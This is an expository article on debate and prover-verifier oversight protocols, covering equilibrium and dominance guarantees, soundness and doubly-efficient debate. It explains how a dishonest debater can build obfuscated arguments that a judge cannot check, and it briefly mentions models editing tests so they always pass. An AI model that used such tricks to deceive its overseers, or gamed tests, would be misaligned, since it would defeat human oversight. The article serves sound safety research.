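# What game-theoretic guarantees of AI oversight protocols promise, and what training still has to supply

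## Debate protocols and the games they define

An oversight protocol sets the rules for an exchange between AI systems and a judge, and the payoffs each side receives at the end. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI system that people trust. The exchange is meant to let the judge correctly reward work it could not assess alone, so that those rewards can train the stronger systems. In the best-known protocol, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and the judge decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it, and computer scientists have since designed several variants and proved theorems about them. These theorems offer quite different game-theoretic guarantees. For example, one may state that honesty is an equilibrium, and another that an honest player wins against every opponent.

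### Why a judge needs help

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, so it depends on the rewards being right. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. They can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can judge whether the backflip is good. In a third kind of task, a person can't tell whether an answer is right, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong. That criticism then needs its own critic, and repeating this step leads to debate.

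Reviewing a large code change is a good example. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues read before the code goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output of pull requests with AI. Output per developer roughly doubled, and so did the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The rate at which the company later reverted changes stayed flat, so this is evidence of a shortage of human attention but not of bad code getting through, though reverts only count the flaws that somebody noticed. Automatic tests fill part of the gap, but models in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests so that they always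 pass (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*).

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate over a pull request might go. Alice, who answers and defends, wrote the code. Bob, who challenges, claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is correct. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library function, saying that the library doesn't behave as Alice supposes. She cites the library's documentation. He replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number, and can reward the right side without reading the pull request.

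All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Code review offers some support. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code took. However, the test set contains only bugs that humans had already confirmed, and with limited compute the reviewer's performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Results with weak judges are also mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adding a critic improved a weaker model's verdicts on code and logic problems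 in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

Prover-verifier games address the same problem without a rival debater. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, pair a powerful but untrusted prover with a weaker, trusted verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. In one example, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates and the verifier looks there. If the image has no blue plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and a well-trained verifier rejects it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, apply the idea to code. The verifier must decide whether the prover's program meets its specification,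 even though the verifier could not have written the program itself.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a game with more roles. One model writes a convincing proof of whatever answer a separate solver gave, a "sneaky" model writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and the verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect.

### From a protocol to a game

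In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn a debate protocol into a game as follows.

1. A question $x$ arrives at random from some distribution $\mu$ of questions.
2. Alice answers yes or no.
3. Alice and Bob exchange messages. Each message is a function of the question and of everything that both have said so far.
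4. The judge runs on the exchange and outputs a number $V^{A,B}(x)$ between −1 and 1.
5. Alice receives that number, and Bob receives its negative.

$A$ and $B$ are Alice's and Bob's strategies. Alice's payoff is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[V^{A,B}(x)]$, the average over the distribution $\mu$ of questions, and Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's.

A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player would do in every situation the rules allow. Bob's strategy settles what he would object to in every possible pull request and how he would respond to every defence Alice might make, including those she never uses. For a neural network, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine all of this. Anil and colleagues therefore treat choosing a strategy as choosing weights, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the set of all language models of a given architecture and size as an example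 of a strategy set. So a model that answers 99 questions in a hundred correctly and lies on the last is playing one strategy, with one average payoff. In this literature, the *honest strategy* is the one that a theorem singles out, which is to answer correctly and follow the play that the protocol prescribes.

The judge's verdict sets the payoffs, so truth affects them only as far as the verdict tracks it. Most theorems assume this link. They replace the human with an oracle, a black box that returns the human judgment on any single question, and let the judge be an efficient algorithm that may consult the oracle. In this idealised setting, Irving and colleagues proved that debate under optimal play settles far harder questions than the judge could settle alone. Their proof does not show that real people judge the small final questions well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment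 safety case sketch based on debate*, list this among the assumptions that a developer would have to defend.

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier is also a player, and training updates its weights. It learns from examples with known correct answers, in the hope that its way of checking will carry over to new inputs.

### The basic definitions

A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most against one particular strategy of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper.

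A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. When two drivers approach each other, both keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. The definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to play each move at random with probability one third. Game theorists call a strategy that randomises between moves *mixed*.

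A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. In an election between two candidates, a voter who cares only about who wins can never do better than voting for their preferred candidate, and doesn't need to predict how others will vote. A dominant strategy may only tie with the alternatives, as voting does in most elections, because a single vote rarely changes the result.

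Both of these definitions assume that the players choose their strategies simultaneously. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and plays a best response. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the highest payoff given that response. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspectee who is tempted to break the rules. When both choose simultaneously, the inspectee randomises between complying and cheating. When the inspector commits first to the same randomised schedule, the inspectee complies for as long as inspections remain. The leader is the player who commits to a strategy first, who need not be the player who speaks first, so Alice is not the leader just because she answers before Bob objects in every debate.

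A game is *zero-sum* if the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. Debate is zero-sum by design. Payoffs that add up to some other constant are equivalent. For example, the two sides' chances of winning add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the total zero without changing either side's preferences. The prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues is not zero-sum, because the prover and verifier both gain when the verifier correctly answers "yes". Their interests conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

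*Completeness* and *soundness* come from complexity theory, where researchers study what a limited verifier can learn from a powerful, untrusted prover. A protocol is complete if a correct answer can be defended successfully, and sound if an incorrect answer can be defeated whatever its defender does. Hammond and Adam-Day give the usual version with error probabilities. If the code meets its specification, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ when it interacts with the intended prover. If the code does not, the verifier rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ against *any* prover. Because a verifier could be perfectly complete by accepting everything, or perfectly sound by rejecting everything, Hammond and Adam-Day also require $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. This excludes any verifier that ignores the code and accepts with a fixed probability $p$, since its errors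 of $1-p$ and $p$ add up to exactly one.

In a debate, completeness means that Alice can win when her answer is correct, and soundness means that Bob can win when it is incorrect. Published theorems differ on whether Bob needs a single strategy that works against every Alice or may tailor his strategy to hers. Li and colleagues prove soundness with a single strategy. They regard soundness with a tailored strategy, which comes with a Stackelberg equilibrium, as technically much weaker.

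### The checking game

Most of these distinctions appear even in a game where each player has two strategies. Alice is either honest or lies. Bob is either alert, finding any flaw and showing it to the judge, or inattentive, letting everything pass. Alice gets 1 if the judge accepts her answer and 0 if the judge rejects it, and Bob gets 1 minus Alice's payoff. Each cell of the table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

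| | Bob is alert | Bob is inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Alice lies | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the pull request example, the top left cell is the case where the code works, Bob searches for a flaw and finds none, and the judge accepts the code. In the top right cell, the code works and Bob does not search, but the verdict and payoffs are the same. In the bottom left cell, Alice knowingly submits broken code, Bob demonstrates the fault, and the judge rejects the code. In the bottom right cell, Alice submits the same broken code but Bob does not search, so the judge accepts it and rewards a false answer.

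The table makes several assumptions that favor oversight. Bob loses nothing by being alert, never misses a flaw when he is alert, and never convinces the judge of a flaw that isn't there. Even so, the two cells on the right contain the same numbers, so the payoffs don't distinguish working code from broken code when Bob is inattentive.

Each row and column stands for a whole policy, as in the larger games. "Alert" describes how Bob would respond to a lie, even if Alice never tells one.

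### Strategies in theorems, weights in training

A theorem about a debate game identifies certain strategies and states how they fare against others. Training starts from a model whose weights already determine some strategy, probably one that mixes good and bad habits. The model plays a batch of debates, the judge scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the messages that scored well more likely. This process repeats many times, usually against an opponent whose weights are also changing. The algorithm never computes an equilibrium or uses the theorem. The final weights depend on the initial weights, which debates happened to come up, and the learning rule.

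Debate researchers have from the start separated what happens at equilibrium from whether training reaches one. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They also hoped that some version of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, would find approximate equilibria and stay near them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of its game, which is a property of the game alone. Buhl and colleagues sketch what a developer would have to argue to call a debate-trained system safe. They treat the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium as separate from the claim that a system in such an equilibrium rarely makes mistakes.

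The theorems about protocols are mainly evidence that equilibrium play is honest. Buhl and colleagues expect that enough training would usually bring models close to equilibrium, since good play earns reward, but they do not know how to guarantee it. How far a theorem about strategies constrains the weights that training produces, and so how much other evidence is needed, may depend on the theorem. The opponent a half-trained model faces matters less if honesty is rewarded against every opponent than if it is rewarded only against an opponent who already plays well.

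## Four strengths of guarantee, from an honest equilibrium to a win against any opponent

Researchers have proved or hoped for four guarantees about honesty in these games. When Alice plays strategy $A$ and Bob plays $B$, Alice's average payoff is $u_A(A,B)$ and Bob's is $u_B(A,B)$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, as in the checking game. The honest strategies are $A^*$ for Alice and $B^*$ for Bob.

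| Guarantee | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Honest equilibrium | $u_A(A^*,B^*) \ge u_A(A,B^*)$ for every $A$, and $u_B(A^*,B^*) \ge u_B(A^*,B)$ for every $B$ |
| Only honest equilibria | For every Nash equilibrium $(A,B)$, Alice's answers under $A$ are correct |
| Dominance | $u_A(A^*,B) \ge u_A(A,B)$ for every $A$ and every $B$ |
| Guaranteed win | $u_A(A^*,B) \ge 1-\delta$ for every $B$, with $\delta$ small |

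For an honest equilibrium, $A^*$ only has to be a best response to one opponent, $B^*$, while dominance requires it to be a best response to every opponent. A guaranteed win only requires $A^*$ to earn a minimum payoff against every opponent, without comparing it with other strategies. Bob should lose when Alice's answer is correct, so he can only have a guaranteed win in debates where her answer is wrong.

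*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds guaranteed wins into its definition of a debate protocol. Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice must convince the judge with probability at least $c$, whatever strategy Bob uses. If the right answer is no, an honest Bob must keep the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most $s$, whatever strategy Alice uses, where $c > \tfrac12 > s$. The honest debater has a fixed computing budget while the opponent may have unlimited computing time, so the definition is one way to make precise the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

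The honest side always wins if nothing in the protocol is random. If human judgments are noisy, the honest side wins only with some probability, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability. An honest side that wins each debate with probability 2/3 wins a majority of three debates with probability about 74%, and a majority of 101 with probability above 99.9%.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct in every Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues had hoped debate would meet this standard of having only honest equilibria. Mechanism designers call the general property full implementation. Kovařík and Carey study when it holds in a toy model, where the question asks for a number that depends on many features of the world. Both debaters propose an answer, then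 take turns truthfully revealing one feature at a time. The judge calculates the expected value of the number given the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to this estimate does better.

Suppose the question is what share of four yes/no features are "yes", and the truth is three out of four. The judge considers yes and no equally likely for any feature it hasn't seen. If each debater may reveal only one feature, the debater who wants a high estimate reveals a yes and the other reveals the only no. The judge's estimate is then $(1+0+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/4=\tfrac12$. Both debaters foresee this and answer one half, so the only equilibrium answer is wrong. In other cases it matters who speaks first, and Kovařík and Carey prove that the equilibrium answers can then fill an interval. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature without the other's help,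 the only equilibrium answer is the true one.

### One strategy for all opponents, or a different one for each

The two versions of soundness are easy to confuse:

- There is one Bob who beats every lying Alice ($\exists B\,\forall A$).
- For every lying Alice, there is some Bob who beats her ($\forall A\,\exists B$).

The one-Bob version implies the other, but the converse is false. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no single move beats all the others.

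The difference can be large in practice. Suppose each possible Alice picks her own secret 30-digit number and submits a program that works on every input except that number. The code contains only a cryptographic hash (a scrambled version) of the number, so reading the code doesn't reveal it. Each of these Alices loses to some Bob whose weights happen to contain her number. But no Bob of realistic size and speed beats all of them, because he would have to search through up to $10^{30}$ inputs. So the weaker version of soundness holds here, but it's almost useless because nothing leads training to the right Bob.

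The gap comes from Bob's limited computing power. In the two-step debate that Irving and colleagues analyse, Alice makes a statement $x$ and Bob makes a reply $y$. Alice wins if she can find an $x$ that survives every possible $y$. If there is no such $x$, then every $x$ has a winning reply, and a Bob with unlimited time can beat every Alice with the single strategy of reading her statement and searching until he finds a winning reply. A Bob with limited time may have no way of finding one.

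In zero-sum games, the minimax theorem lets us swap the two quantifiers if, for every *randomising* Alice too, there is some Bob who beats her. That condition fails in the example because no realistic Bob does well against an Alice who draws a new secret number each time.

### Which guarantees imply which

A guaranteed win implies dominance up to $\delta$. No strategy can earn more than 1, and honesty earns at least $1-\delta$ against every Bob, so for any alternative $A$ and any $B$,

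$$u_A(A,B)-u_A(A^*,B)\;\le\;1-(1-\delta)\;=\;\delta.$$

If Alice wins 99% of debates by being honest, whoever her opponent is, she can never gain more than one percentage point by switching to another strategy. Dominance in turn implies an honest equilibrium, because if $A^*$ and $B^*$ are both dominant, each is a best response to the other and neither side gains by switching alone.

The converses are false. In a game where two players each get 1 if both are honest and 0 otherwise, honesty is dominant, because it earns 1 instead of 0 against an honest partner and ties at 0 against a dishonest one. But both being dishonest is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to honesty alone still gets 0. So dominance doesn't rule out dishonest equilibria, and it doesn't guarantee a win, since an honest player gets 0 against a dishonest partner.

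A game can also have only honest equilibria without honesty being dominant. This happens in the checking game if the judge wrongly rejects two in five correct answers. Honest Alice then earns 0.6 whatever Bob does, while lying earns her 0 if Bob is alert and 1 if he is inattentive. If Alice lies with any positive probability, Bob's best response is to be alert, and against an alert Bob she does better by being honest. She is therefore honest in every equilibrium. But honesty is not dominant, because lying earns her more when Bob is inattentive.

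An honest equilibrium on its own is the weakest of the four, because there may be others. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a game where this might happen. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing objection to the other side's last argument, and the debater whose argument it defeats loses 2. Conceding scores 0. Suppose that Alice replies to every false objection with a true one. A false objection then earns Bob 1 point and promptly costs him 2, so he does better to concede. (If the debate stops before Alice can reply with probability $p$, the false objection is worth $1-2(1-p)$ to him on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half.)

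However, every argument, true or false, may have some misleading objection that the judge finds convincing. Against an opponent who uses these, true objections lose points just as false ones do, so honesty has no advantage. The essay's author later conceded that the case for this scoring rule over a zero-sum one was weak, but the worry about several equilibria doesn't depend on that case.

In a debate whose payoffs add up to one, guarantees for both sides together rule out dishonest equilibria, or nearly rule them out. Suppose that honest Alice gets a payoff of at least $1-\delta$ against every strategy of Bob's, and that for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that wins at least a share $1-s$ of the debates on questions she answers wrongly. Take any equilibrium, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of questions Alice answers wrongly in it.

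1. Alice earns at least $1-\delta$, since otherwise she would gain by switching to $A^*$.
2. Bob therefore earns at most $\delta$.
3. Bob earns at least $\epsilon(1-s)$, since otherwise he would gain by switching to the strategy that catches her.
4. So $\epsilon(1-s)\le\delta$, which means $\epsilon\le\delta/(1-s)$.

The weaker version of soundness is enough for this argument, because in an equilibrium Bob has adapted to this particular Alice. If honesty never loses ($\delta=0$), Alice makes no errors in equilibrium, even if Bob catches only one lie in 64.

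That conclusion is fragile because training reaches an equilibrium only approximately, if at all. If each side could gain up to $\eta$ by switching strategies, the same four steps give $\epsilon\le(\delta+2\eta)/(1-s)$. With $\delta=0$, $\eta=0.001$ and one lie in 64 caught, the bound on Alice's error rate is about 13%.

### "Honesty always wins" and "only honesty wins"

If the judge accepts every answer, honest Alice is guaranteed to win, and honesty is also dominant by the derivation above. But the game is useless for oversight, because Alice also wins whenever she lies.

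This is because dominance in the sense used so far is *weak*, meaning it allows ties. A *strictly* dominant strategy is better than every alternative against every opponent. Most guarantees for honesty in debate are of the weak kind: honesty is always a winning move, but it may not be the only one. In the checking game, suppose Bob is alert with probability $q$. Honest Alice earns 1 and lying Alice earns $1-q$, so the advantage of honesty is $q$. If Bob is never alert, a model that already lies gets a perfect score, and reinforcement learning does not push it toward honesty. If honest work lowers Alice's payoff by a small amount $k$, for example because correct code takes longer to write, then lying earns more whenever $q<k$.

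A strict incentive to be honest has to come from soundness, which is Bob's ability to defeat a wrong answer. Suppose a protocol gives the honest debater on either side a win probability of at least 2/3 against any opponent, and Alice chooses which side to argue. If Bob plays the honest strategy, she wins at least 2/3 of the time with the right answer and at most 1/3 of the time with the wrong one, so honesty raises her chance of winning by at least 1/3. If Bob is worse than the honest debater at exposing lies, Alice is still guaranteed to win at least 2/3 of the time when she is honest, but she may win just as often by lying.

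### What "honest" covers

In most of these theorems, Alice being honest means only that her answer to the original question is correct, whatever she believes or intends. A lucky guess therefore counts as honest, while a sincere mistake is treated the same as a lie. Correctness also depends on human judgment. In the 2023 definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the right answer is what a specified procedure would output if it could consult human judgment whenever it needed to. If people share a mistaken view that affects those judgments, an honest debater will report the answer that follows from the mistake.

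The honest strategy also specifies how Alice should support her answer, but the soundness theorems may not guarantee a penalty if she departs from it. Li and colleagues consider a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice correctly answers that the claim holds, but lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting it and 33 as not, when one of the 33 does support it. In their protocol, Bob checks a paper drawn at random from the 66, so he never finds the error. Their soundness theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only debates in which the top-level answer is wrong.

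This example also qualifies their description of honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. Bob would win the debate by going straight to the misfiled paper, but he would lose it by playing the prescribed strategy. For Bob, the theorem supports dominance only against an Alice whose main answer is wrong, and only after enough repetitions, because his chance of catching her in a single run may be quite small. Repetition works well here because an honest Alice never loses, so one loss in many runs shows that she departed from honest play.

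*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when every statement is true and the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true points to make and how to frame them.

### The opponent that each guarantee calls for

Whom Alice should debate during training depends on which of the four guarantees holds. If the only guarantee is that an honest equilibrium exists, she needs an opponent who already plays that equilibrium. Her best response to a half-trained Bob may be to lie, and the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise. If every equilibrium is honest, it doesn't matter which one training finds, but both models have to get close to one, which requires Bob to have adapted to the current Alice.

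With dominance or a guaranteed win, the trainer can pair an honest Alice with a weak, erratic or much stronger Bob without teaching her that honesty loses. But to teach a dishonest Alice that lying loses, the trainer still needs a Bob who exposes lies often enough for the difference in reward to outweigh noise and any disadvantage of honest work.

The order of the quantifiers determines how long a good Bob stays useful. If one Bob beats every lying Alice, a developer who finds him can keep using him as Alice changes. If Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, he may need retraining each time she finds a new way to lie. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant than when Bob has to adapt to an Alice who commits first. This is plausible for the reasons above, but they give no experiments to support it.

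In some cases the trainer needs no opposing model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses interactive proofs in which a verifier questions a single prover. The honest prover needs only moderate (polynomial) computation, and the verifier needs far less and consults human judgment on only a small part of the task. The proofs are still sound against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. In the construction the paper builds on, $\sigma$ repetitions reduce the chance of a successful lie to $2^{-\sigma}$, so twenty repetitions bring it below one in a million but take twenty times the work.

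The verifier's own questions serve the same purpose as Bob in a debate, so the incentive against lying doesn't depend on how well a second model has learned to play. This isn't possible for every task. The main theorems about single provers fail when the task involves human judgments that the verifier can only query, without seeing the process that produces them, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to competing debaters in 2023. Li and colleagues describe single-prover proofs that work for such tasks when the final answer wouldn't change if a small share of the judgments were wrong, or when the judgments have a special algebraic structure.

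## What the debate theorems assume about optimal play

The first theorem about debate assumes optimal play, meaning that neither debater ever makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under this assumption, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class. Later theorems require less of the debaters, but they restrict the problems or need a much longer written argument.

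### The PSPACE theorem

Complexity theorists sort problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the input gets longer. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a given position in a board game with a limited number of moves. A program can try every line of play one at a time, remembering only the current one, so it needs little memory but may run for exponentially many steps.

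A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle problems in P. If one AI system proposes solutions for the judge to check, this extends to NP. Debate extends it further because of a textbook fact: every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as the question of whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Here is a small formula of this kind, in which each variable is 0 or 1:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad (x=1 \text{ or } y=1)\ \text{ and }\ y\neq z$$

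Alice claims the formula is true and Bob claims it is false. Alice chooses the "there exists" variables and Bob chooses the "for all" variables, in the order they appear.

1. Alice chooses $x=1$.
2. Bob chooses $y$, say $y=0$.
3. Alice chooses the opposite value for $z$, here $z=1$.
4. The judge substitutes the three values, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner.

Alice also wins if Bob chooses $y=1$, since she then chooses $z=0$. If the last two quantifiers are swapped, so that the formula begins $\exists x\,\exists z\,\forall y$, Alice has to choose $z$ before Bob chooses $y$. Bob can then copy her value, which makes the second condition fail, so the new formula is false and Bob can always win. In general, the player who is right about the formula has a winning strategy, so the winner under optimal play reveals whether the formula is true. A formula with 100 variables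 has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, but the judge checks only the one that the debate produces.

The same idea works in a debate about a number, such as how many primes there are up to 16. There are six, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Asked to split her count between the two halves of the range, she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice says that one of the three is between 9 and 12 and two are between 13 and 16, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the last claim, and she has to name either 15 or 16 as a prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether one number is prime, and doubling the range adds one round to the debate.

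### Where the proof uses optimal play

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing time, but choosing well can require an enormous amount of computation. In the formula game, a player deciding between 0 and 1 may have to work out who wins every possible continuation. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the true count in each range to see where Alice is lying. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among $n$-bit numbers takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ when $n=200$.

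The side with the truth also has to avoid errors. If Alice opens with $x=0$ in the first formula, Bob replies $y=0$ and wins, even though the formula is true. In a longer debate where she makes 50 choices, gets each one right with probability 99%, and faces a Bob who exploits any error, she wins only about 61% of the time. The theorem doesn't require her opponent to play optimally, since a winning strategy beats any reply. It guarantees that the side with the truth has such a strategy, but the strategy may be impossible to compute in practice.

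The proof also needs a judge who evaluates the final position correctly. For each problem in PSPACE, Irving and colleagues choose a suitable polynomial-time algorithm as the judge. One of their worries about human judges is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems plausible. They expect debate to work if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and treat whether people are above it as an empirical question.

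Their experiment with handwritten digits separates errors by the judge from errors by the debaters. Two debaters saw an image, each claimed that it showed a particular digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a neural network judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels without a debate. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely, so their play was close to optimal. The liar still won about one debate in nine, often by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. This is evidence that good play can make a weak judge much more accurate, but the experiment didn't train any debaters.

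Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy for debates with human judges, and they don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They hoped that equilibrium play in real debates would be honest and that training would get close to it, but the theorem establishes neither. They planned to use self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs, but they knew of no theory explaining why it should converge. They called the hope that nearly optimal debaters are honest "far from a solid argument".

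### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error.

Their simplest illustration uses a large number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know that $N$ isn't prime, because fast algorithms can check this without finding its factors. But nobody knows a fast algorithm for ordinary computers that finds the factors if $N$ is large enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the following version, which uses many intervals.

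1. Alice falsely claims that $N$ is prime.
2. She divides the possible factors into a million intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $N$.
3. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, because $N$ has factors.
4. To win, he has to pick an interval that contains a factor. He can't do so reliably without effectively factoring $N$.
5. If he picks any other interval, Alice's claim about it is true and he loses.

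At most two of the million intervals contain one of the secret primes, so a random choice has a chance of at most two in a million of catching Alice. Repeatedly halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help, because Bob would have to guess the right half every time.

The PSPACE theorem still holds in this example, because a Bob with unlimited computing time would factor $N$, choose the right interval and win. The example violates the assumption that Bob can carry out the search that optimal play requires. It also reverses the central claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alice only has to write down a list of intervals, while Bob has to solve a problem that may be infeasible. Giving both debaters equal computing power does not help, because Alice doesn't know where the factors are either.

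The judge can't simply side with Bob when he says that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano imagine an honest debater who proves that $N$ is composite by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. The opponent replies that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who can't locate a flaw, and individual steps that nearly always turn out to be correct when checked. To tell the debates apart, the judge would have to know that flaws are easy to find in one argument but not in the other. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could probably explain this in the factoring case, where the difference in difficulty is well known. They were more worried about the physics debates, where obfuscated arguments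 looked much more like honest ones.

They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks some statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

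Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, which is a reason to take the problem seriously outside cryptography. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They had earlier hoped that debaters could use their expertise to move through an argument too large for anyone to write out, but they now concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use randomness.

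In two cases, a debater can still find flaws by searching. Either the argument is small enough to search completely, or it is so robust that its conclusion can only be wrong if many steps are wrong. Prover-estimator debate and sensitivity-based debate, the two main protocols developed since then, build on the second case.

Another approach is for Bob to test Alice with a question he already knows the answer to. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the factors of the product. If she claims that an interval contains no factor when it does, he can prove her wrong. This only works if Bob can produce questions whose answers he knows and that Alice can't distinguish from those in the real debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, in which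 producing even one such question together with its answer is computationally hard.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dealt with obfuscation by making Alice write out an argument in which a person could check every step. Suppose everyone agrees in advance on a procedure $M$ for answering the question. $M$ may be instructions in ordinary language, such as a plan for reviewing the medical literature, and some steps may call for human judgment. If $M$ takes $T$ steps, the debate runs as follows.

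1. Alice writes out the whole run of $M$ on the question, step by step. Where $M$ calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking for at most one human judgment.
4. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

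If the correct answer is "yes" and Alice records the run faithfully, Bob has no wrong step to name. If the correct answer is "no" but Alice's record ends in "yes", the record must depart from the true run somewhere, and the first step where it departs is wrong given the entries before it. Bob can find this step by running $M$ himself and comparing the two records, so each honest debater needs only about $T\log T$ steps of computation. If $T$ grows polynomially with the length of the question, so does the honest debaters' work.

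The theorem says that for every problem that such a procedure decides, there are efficient strategies $A$ and $B$ and an efficient judge $V$ such that for every question $x$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{correct answer yes:}\quad & \forall B'\;\; V \text{ accepts in the debate } (A,B'),\\
\text{correct answer no:}\quad & \forall A'\;\; V \text{ rejects in the debate } (A',B).
\end{aligned}$$

Unlimited computing time doesn't help the opponents $A'$ and $B'$, because no amount of computation can produce a false record without a false step, or a false step in a true record. $A$ and $B$ are also fixed before the question and the opponent are chosen. The theorem therefore provides one Bob who beats every lying Alice, which is the stronger of the two versions of soundness.

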